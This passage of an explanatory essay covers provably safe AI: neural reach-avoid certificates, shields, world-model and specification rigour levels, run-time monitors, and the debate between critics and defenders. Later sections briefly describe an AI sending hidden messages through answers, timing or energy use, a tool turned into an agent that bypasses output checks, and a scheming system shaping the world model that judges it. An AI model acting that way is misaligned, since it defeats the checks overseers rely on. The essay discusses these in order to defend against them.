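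Let *L_V*, *L_f* and *L_π* be the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the world model and the policy. The expected drop in *V* then changes by at most

*K* = *L_V* (*L_f* (*L_π* + 1) + 1)

per unit of distance. If every state lies within τ of a grid point, the verifier requires a drop of more than τ*K* at each grid point. Between grid points the drop can shrink by at most τ*K*, so it stays positive everywhere.

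Grids grow exponentially, as shields do. With a spacing of 0.01 over a range of length 2 in each dimension, a grid has 40,000 points in two dimensions and 6.4 × 10¹³ in six. At a million checks a second, checking the larger grid once would take about two years, and the loop may need several rounds.

A value of *p* closer to 1 also requires a finer grid. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) point out in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* that *V* has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − *p*) between the starting states and the unsafe ones. If these are a distance of 1 apart and *p* is 0.99, *L_V* is at least 99. With *L_f* and *L_π* both equal to 1, *K* is at least 297, so a spacing of 0.01 would require *V* to drop by about 3 at each point. That is impossible at the starting states, where *V* is between 0 and 1, so the spacing would have to be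 about 0.003. For *p* = 0.999999 it would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which means about 3.6 × 10¹³ points in only two dimensions.

Badings and colleagues therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of *V*. For *p* = 0.999999, the logarithm only has to reach 13.8, while *V* itself would have to reach a million. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants, since the usual method multiplies separate bounds for each layer and can greatly overstate the constant for the whole network. In one small example, the usual bound is 10 and theirs is 4.

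### What the early experiments proved

Žikelić and colleagues first tested the loop on three tasks with two-dimensional states and a three-hour time limit. They compared it with a simpler method that first proves the system will reach the target and then looks for a safety bound.

| Task | Simpler method | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system with limited control | 83.4% | 93.3% |
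| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | Failed | 90.4% |

The percentages are the highest success probabilities each method proved. Even the best allows for failure in about one run in fifteen, far more than anyone would accept on a power grid.

A second experiment started from poorly trained policies. When the researchers kept the policy fixed and trained only the certificate, the search failed on all three tasks. When they trained both networks, the loop repaired two of the policies, with proved probabilities of 96.7 and 80.9 per cent, but not the pendulum's. Joint training can therefore change a policy into one that is provable, but it needs a decent starting point.

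Badings and colleagues later proved much higher success probabilities. On four two-dimensional tasks, including these three, they proved 99.9999 per cent in under three minutes on average. On the pendulum, their version of the older method took 12 minutes to prove 80 per cent and could not reliably prove 90 per cent. In three dimensions, they proved 99.9999 per cent for one system and 99.99 per cent for a robot moving in a plane, each within ten minutes. On a four-dimensional system, which was near the limit of the method, they proved 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs.

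### Splitting a task into steps

Dividing a hard task into smaller ones can make it tractable. In the 2023 paper, Žikelić and colleagues used a square floor with nine rooms, where an agent must cross from one corner to the opposite one without touching a wall, while random noise disturbs every move. The direct method, which treats the crossing as a single task, found no proof, and the policy it started from sometimes hit the walls.

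Their compositional method represents the task as a graph, with the centres of rooms as nodes and journeys between them as edges. It trains a policy and certificate for each journey, allowing up to four hours for each. The target region of one journey is the starting region of the next, so multiplying the probabilities proved for each journey gives a guarantee for the whole route. The successful route had three journeys, with proved probabilities of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent, and an overall guarantee of 33.0 per cent. The method could not prove a guarantee for the most obvious route, through the bottom right room.

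A 33 per cent guarantee is better than none, but it is low because the modest bounds for each step are multiplied together. A 99 per cent guarantee over three steps requires about 99.7 per cent for each step. The experiment predates the logarithmic certificates, which prove much higher probabilities for single tasks, so repeating it with them would probably give a higher guarantee.

### Larger systems

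In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) build the check into training. They divide the state space into cells, compute the worst possible violation in each cell, and train the networks to reduce the total. Once the total reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere and needs no separate verification. The method splits cells where the bounds are too loose and merges cells that pass easily. It also works in continuous time, where random disturbances act at every instant.

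| System | Dimensions | What they trained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Controller and certificate | 5 minutes |
| Chaotic Lorenz system | 3 | Controller and certificate | 4 hours |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | Controller and certificate | 23 hours |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | Certificate only | 11 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | Certificate only | 71 minutes |
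| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | Certificate only | 32 hours |

Every row has a proved success probability of 95 per cent. The aircraft must move from near-hover to forward flight, a much more realistic task than the pendulum, although the model covers only the aircraft's longitudinal motion. Geometric Brownian motion is a standard random process that can have any number of dimensions, so it tests how well a method scales rather than how useful it is. An earlier method ran out of memory on it in three dimensions.

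Kong and colleagues also handled a ten-dimensional system in about a minute and a half by testing a million random states instead of covering the space with cells. With very high confidence, the certificate's conditions then hold everywhere except in a region with at most about 0.013 per cent of the sampling probability. The risk of failure could still be higher than 0.013 per cent, because the controller might steer the system into that region, and the bound on success applies only if the conditions hold there too.

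Algebra can sometimes replace the grid. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) represents both the controller and the certificate as polynomials and finds them together by convex optimisation. Writing a polynomial as a sum of squares proves that it is never negative. The method handles both finite and infinite horizons. Sum-of-squares methods also scale poorly, and they need a model with a suitable algebraic form.

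For deterministic systems, *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) trains a neural controller and certificate, using a logical solver to verify them. Kong and colleagues note that such solvers slow down as dimensions are added and can return false counterexamples.

### Richer specifications and systems with many parts

Unlike a reach-avoid requirement, which ends when the system arrives, many real requirements never end, such as "return to the charger again and again, forever". These belong to a broad class called *omega-regular* properties. To certify one, researchers combine the system with an automaton that tracks progress towards the requirement, then look for a certificate for the combined system. Badings and colleagues observe that a 2024 algorithm for this needed restrictive assumptions to be practical. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*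 (2026) cites a newer paper by Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues on "complete" certificates for such properties. Completeness normally means that a certificate exists whenever the property holds, but it doesn't make the certificate easy to find.

Systems with many interacting parts need a different kind of composition from the nine rooms, where only one policy runs at a time. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026, funded by ARIA) sets out a mathematical framework for it. Each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Suppose a battery is proven never to send more than 5 megawatts, and a transformer is proven safe as long as it receives no more than 6. An engineer can then connect them after checking only that 5 is less than 6, without redoing either proof.

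Lyapunov functions require more care, because a disturbance in one part can slow the recovery of another. Suppose each part's function, *V*₁ or *V*₂, falls at a rate equal to its own value when the part is left alone. If the first part can reduce the rate at which *V*₂ falls by up to 0.5*V*₁, the sum *V*₁ + *V*₂ still falls at a rate of at least 0.5*V*₁ + *V*₂. If the reduction can reach 2*V*₁, the sum may rise and no longer proves stability, although a weighted sum might. Capucci and Myers use the term *slack* for the margin that a connection uses up, and their rules add the slack from successive connections to check that enough of the decrease remains.

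This could ease the problem of dimensions. Two three-dimensional grids with a spacing of 0.01 have 16 million points in total, compared with 6.4 × 10¹³ for one six-dimensional grid. The saving would be smaller in practice, because each component's proof must also cover its possible inputs. The work is purely theoretical so far. Its Lyapunov results apply to deterministic equations, and Capucci and Myers leave supermartingales to future work.

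### AI proof search and controllers

The controllers described above were found mostly by gradient descent on small networks, without a language model, so they are not examples of the general AI progress that ARIA was counting on when it cancelled its machine-learning award. The phrase "neural proof", as in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), refers to a certificate in the form of a neural network, not a theorem written by a language model.

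Success in pure mathematics is only indirect evidence about this task. A mathematical theorem is a fixed statement, whereas here the search can change the policy to make the proof easier. The finished proof may consist of hundreds of thousands of numerical checks, which are the main obstacle to scale. A better theorem prover would not shrink a six-dimensional grid, but it could help avoid the grid, for instance by finding an algebraic certificate or a good way to split the system into parts. A certified controller for a system on which the training loop fails would be a convincing demonstration.

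### Choosing between a shield and a certificate

A certificate suits a policy that will stay fixed, in a smooth system with few dimensions and a known model of the disturbances. It adds no delay at runtime and never overrides the policy. It can also prove that the policy reaches its goal, whereas the basic shields only keep the policy out of unsafe states. But a certificate covers just one policy, so retraining the network may invalidate it, and the verifier has to check it again. A shield keeps its guarantee when the policy changes, so it is the better choice for an agent that is still learning or too large to analyse.

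The two also work well together, because an engineer can certify a shield's backup controller. The certificate then guarantees that, from any state *x* below the threshold, the backup controller reaches an unsafe state with probability at most *V*(*x*)(1 − *p*). For the cleaning robot on tile 3, this bound is 9/243, or 3.7 per cent. A shield can compare this bound with its risk budget. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers the use of certificates during operation, and *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) covers models whose probabilities depend on parameters.

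### When the search fails

A search can fail even when the policy is safe, because the certificate network may be too small, the grid too coarse, the Lipschitz bound too loose or the time limit too short. Chance also affects the outcome, as in the four-dimensional test, where only half the runs succeeded.

A counterexample from the verifier is a state where the candidate certificate breaks a condition, not a record of an accident, and often the candidate is at fault. If the training loop had proposed 5^(*k* − 1) for the cleaning robot, the expected value would have risen by 16 per cent at each step, and the verifier would have rejected it on every tile from 1 to 5, even though the robot was just as safe as before. To show that a policy breaks its specification, an engineer needs evidence about the policy itself, such as a proved lower bound on its probability of failure or enough failures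 in simulation to rule out bad luck. Without a certificate or such evidence, the policy's safety remains unknown, and an operator who requires a proof should keep the policy behind a shield or not deploy it.

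## Checking the world model and the specification behind the proof

A controller can have a valid proof and still be dangerous, because the proof depends on a world model and a specification that may be wrong. Suppose the toy grid's model gives a normal grid a 0.02 chance of becoming strained at each step, but in a heatwave the real chance is 0.2. The probability of a blackout within fifteen minutes is then 0.0036, more than three times the limit, although the proven figure of 0.0004 is still correct for the model. The specification may also permit harm. If it counts only grid-wide blackouts, a controller could satisfy it by cutting off a town whenever the grid is strained.

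Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out failures caused by bugs in the landing software. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so the proof did not address the other four-fifths. Hardware can also undermine a proof about software. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until bits in neighbouring cells flip. A model of the software alone would rule out such flips.

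### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5, according to how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed |
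| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written with AI's help, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 3 is feasible for much of a power grid, since engineers already have equations for lines, transformers and batteries. Level 4 is far more ambitious because nobody can calculate a grid's behaviour particle by particle. Researchers would have to build layers of approximation and prove that each is sound. The paper places hand-built models at level 4 or 5, which seems too high, because few come with a proof that connects them to physics.

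Level 5 works only for requirements on the agent's own output, such as a cap on the power it releases. It can't guarantee that a controller will prevent blackouts, because it allows for every power line failing at once. A single system can combine levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of its users.

The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7.

| Level | Specification |
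|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates safety |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI system |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks define some of the concepts |
| 5 | Parts written by AI, all audited by people |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |

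Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications, such as a limit on the probability that a robot collides with something. A level 7 specification would require formal answers to most questions of ethics and politics.

It often helps to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can say formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but "the car hits nobody" is much easier to define. For vaguer ideas such as harm, engineers may have to use a measurable substitute. An agent that optimises hard for the substitute can satisfy it while still causing harm, an instance of Goodhart's law. The specification can also be learned from human choices, but most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several different sets of preferences.

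### Allowing for whatever people might do

A world model can support a safety proof without predicting exactly what will happen. In an over-approximation, like the ones behind shields, every real state has at least one counterpart in the model, and the model allows a matching step for anything the real system can do next. If every path in the model is safe, the real system's path is safe too. In an early 2025 defence of the approach, Nora Ammann gives the example of a model that only puts an upper limit on a temperature, which can be correct even though the model doesn't predict the temperature itself.

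This matters most when the world model includes people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable, so they suggest that the model assign each person a set of possible behaviours. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set, however unlikely.

Suppose a delivery robot moves at 1 metre per second and can stop within a second, covering at most 1 metre. If people can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, the robot will always stop before contact if it brakes when someone comes within 3 metres. The proof needs no model of their psychology, so it holds even if they are distracted, drunk or hostile. It doesn't cover someone running at 8 metres per second, and allowing for runners would raise the distance to 9 metres, so the robot would hardly move on a busy pavement.

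### How errors in the model accumulate

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 0.99 for 100 steps but only 0.37 for 10,000. On a grid with five-minute steps, 100 steps take about eight hours and 10,000 take about five weeks. To keep the bound at 0.99 for five weeks, ε would have to be about one in a million.

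This risk adds to the risk the proof already allows. The toy grid's proof uses about 0.0004 of its limit of 0.001, which leaves 0.0006 for errors in the model over three steps, so ε can be at most about 0.0002.

The formula also needs a slightly stronger assumption than the paper states. ε must limit the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. If it limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, errors at different steps could fall in different runs. The guarantee is then 1 − *n*ε, which is zero for 10,000 steps.

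The paper gives no method for establishing ε. Observing the grid for 30,000 steps without an error, which would take about 15 weeks, would support an ε of 0.0001 with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting an ε of one in a million would take about 28 years. These figures assume that conditions stay the same, as the million-mile driving test did. But a new controller may change them by taking the grid into states that human operators avoided. If it was trained in the model, it may steer the grid towards states where the model's predictions are too optimistic. Errors in a probabilistic model are also hard to recognise, since one blackout doesn't refute a model that gives blackouts a probability of 0.01.

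### Models learned from data

When the probabilities in a model are uncertain, statistics can supply the ranges that the verifier has to cover. Suppose engineers observe a normal grid for 10,000 steps. It becomes strained 200 times, and 2 of those cases end in a blackout. The estimated probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, as in the toy model. Their 95 per cent upper limits are about 0.0225 and 0.031, which together allow a blackout probability of about 0.0014, so the controller fails verification. Most of the uncertainty comes from the strained state, which the engineers have seen only 200 times because a well-run system rarely enters its most dangerous states.

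A learned model can also make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, proposes keeping many theories that fit the data, weighting each by its plausibility, and bounding the harm across them. Suppose two theories with weights of 0.60 and 0.39 put the risk of an action at 0.001 and 0.002, while a third, with a weight of 0.01, puts it at 0.2. The weighted average is about 0.003, but a cautious system that still considers the third theory plausible would treat the risk as 0.2.

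Calculating the weights exactly is usually infeasible. Dalrymple and colleagues describe neural networks that learn to sample theories in proportion to their weights, and expect these networks to approach the right answer with more computation. A bound of this kind can still fail if the true theory is not among the candidates or the sampling misses it.

### Checking the model while the agent runs

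A run-time monitor compares what happens with what the model allows. If the model is an over-approximation, a single observation outside it shows that it's wrong. Showing that a probabilistic model is wrong requires evidence accumulated over multiple observations.

For the toy grid, a monitor could compare the model's 0.02 chance of a normal grid becoming strained with the heatwave's 0.2. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 10 each time a normal grid becomes strained, and by about 0.82 each time it stays normal. If the model is right, the expected score never rises, so the score is a supermartingale, like the certificates described earlier, and its chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. In a real heatwave, the score would take about two hours on average to reach 100. By then the grid would typically have been strained about four times, with a 1 per cent chance of a blackout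 each time.

A monitor is therefore most useful when the first errors are harmless and a backup controller is ready to take over. The backup's proof should not depend on the assumption that failed. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for self-driving cars, with a backup that makes weaker assumptions about the road and meets fewer safety rules.

The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. His complaint about the word "guaranteed" is fair, but monitoring still has a purpose because the guarantee is conditional.

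### Missing rules and data

Dickson argues that the most serious threats involve biology and society, for which nobody has complete rules or enough data. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of biological time in a minimal cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, all of them more complex. Mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection to a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines with safety proofs. He says this would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

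Omohundro replies that they meant a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would approve a list, and the proof would show that the machine can make nothing else. This answers the objection to their proposal, since checking a sequence against a list requires no biology, but the board still has to judge each sequence. It doesn't answer the objection to a more ambitious example in the 2024 paper, in which an AI system verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit.

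Ammann defends something closer to that example. She argues that to show a virus can't infect people, it is enough to show that no pairing of one of its proteins with a protein on the surface of human cells could let it in. This test is a good example of over-approximation, since it would also rule out some useful gene therapies. It avoids simulating a body, but it would need a proven limit on the errors in predicting how proteins interact. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson had mentioned another, inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Ammann concedes that her wider plan for biosecurity is too hard for current capabilities.

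The defenders have a better case on the need for complete data. Omohundro points out that we can know how far a weight on a spring can travel without simulating it, because its energy is conserved and limits the motion forever. An upper bound on the starting energy is enough, so the exact starting position doesn't matter. However, there is no known equivalent limit for bodies or societies.

Ammann largely accepts the objection as it applies to society. Dickson notes that a chatbot's developer can't know where an answer will end up, and that a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. Ammann agrees that the approach is unpromising for chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals do, but she recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems.

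Dickson also accuses the proponents of promising a zero failure rate. Agustín Martínez Suñe correctly replies that the 2024 framework asks only for a limit on the probability of harm. Dickson answers that a guarantee allowing a 1 per cent chance of producing a bioweapon would be of little interest. This shows that the limit must be very low, though not necessarily zero, and ε must then be just as low.

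### Loose models and human psychology

Engineers formally verified parts of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and similar methods work for other machines with well-understood motion. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far in calling it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. But the ACAS X proof assumed that aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults. Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber on its bat with three extra springs, and there is no proven limit on the error.

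Human psychology is the hardest case for both the world model and the specification. Ammann had written that the approach is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. Another critic asked her how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. One commenter suggested assuming that nobody can be manipulated by a message of fewer than *N* bits, and limiting how much the AI can communicate.

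Ammann had described a way to enforce such a limit. If a proof shows that an answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This blocks hidden messages in the answer itself, though the AI could still send information through its timing or energy use. Most useful tasks, such as designing a bridge, also have many correct answers. A stricter specification could require the cheapest design, but proving that a design is the cheapest is usually much harder than proving that it is safe.

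The commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for *N*. The proposal avoids modelling psychology by preventing the AI from saying much, so it can't make an adviser or chatbot safe.

### Specifications nobody can write

According to *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the framework hasn't solved the safety problem but has "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time analysing threats directly.

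Moving the problem can still be worthwhile, because people can read and dispute a written assumption but not the weights of a neural network. Ammann adds that a specification doesn't have to cover all human values. It can forbid certain states in a particular setting, or require only that a backup controller can always recover.

That works when engineers can say which states are dangerous, but less well when the danger is an unknown flaw in someone else's system. One commenter asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an undiscovered bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Omohundro's answer is to verify the server too and redesign infrastructure to withstand attack. This is a reasonable long-term plan, but an agent's safety remains unproven as long as the agent can reach unverified systems.

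Omohundro also suggests translating existing engineering rules into formal language, so that a computer can check whether an AI-designed bridge follows them. A critic replied that these rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could design one that follows every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agreed that current practices would not withstand powerful adversaries. Proving that a design follows a rule is therefore useful only if the designer can't exploit loopholes in the rule.

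Dalrymple and colleagues also defend the approach more generally, arguing that if nobody can model the world well enough to verify an AI system, then presumably no other method can ensure its safety either. They add that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate world models are possible. But experts may be unable to audit an accurate model inside a neural network, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability can conflict.

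### Whether verified systems can compete

Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that verified software won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and that networks with billions of parameters are far too large to verify. Ammann and Omohundro reply that the proof would cover the AI's output, not its weights.

This answers the objection about size, but it answers the one about competitiveness only for tasks that someone can specify formally. The critic who raised psychology also asked what share of economically valuable work those tasks make up. Neither Ammann nor Omohundro gave an estimate, and ARIA cancelled the award that might have investigated the question.

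Hatfield-Dodds also warns that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Checking outputs prevents this only if no action can bypass the check. Omohundro wants hardware and infrastructure to enforce the check, but acknowledges that small, capable models running on phones make this much harder.

### What people still have to review

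Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs much more than with models and specifications. In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA similarly expects that as AI agents produce more proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must understand and audit carefully. A small program can reject a bad proof no matter who wrote it, but no program can confirm from the text alone that an assumption about the world is true, such as that a grid has no heatwaves.

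When proofs are easy to generate, a bad assumption can become more dangerous, because automated search is good at finding assumptions that make a theorem easy to prove. In ordinary logic, contradictory assumptions imply every statement. If a world model accidentally includes the assumptions that a battery is always full and that it is sometimes empty, an agent can prove that any controller is safe. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for an example that satisfies all the assumptions at once. The reviewer can also submit policies that everyone agrees are bad, such as the one that cuts off a town, and see whether the specification rules them out.

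ARIA is funding tools that help reviewers find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. AI can do much of this work, but Ammann opposes letting it write world models without human review, since a mistaken or scheming system could then shape the standard used to judge its own work.

Reviewers also have to confirm that the proof is about the right system. Dickson asks how the buyer of a DNA synthesis machine would know that its circuits match the ones in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but ARIA still lists the problem as an open challenge. The limit on risk also needs human judgement, because whether one blackout in a thousand is tolerable depends partly on who would lose power.
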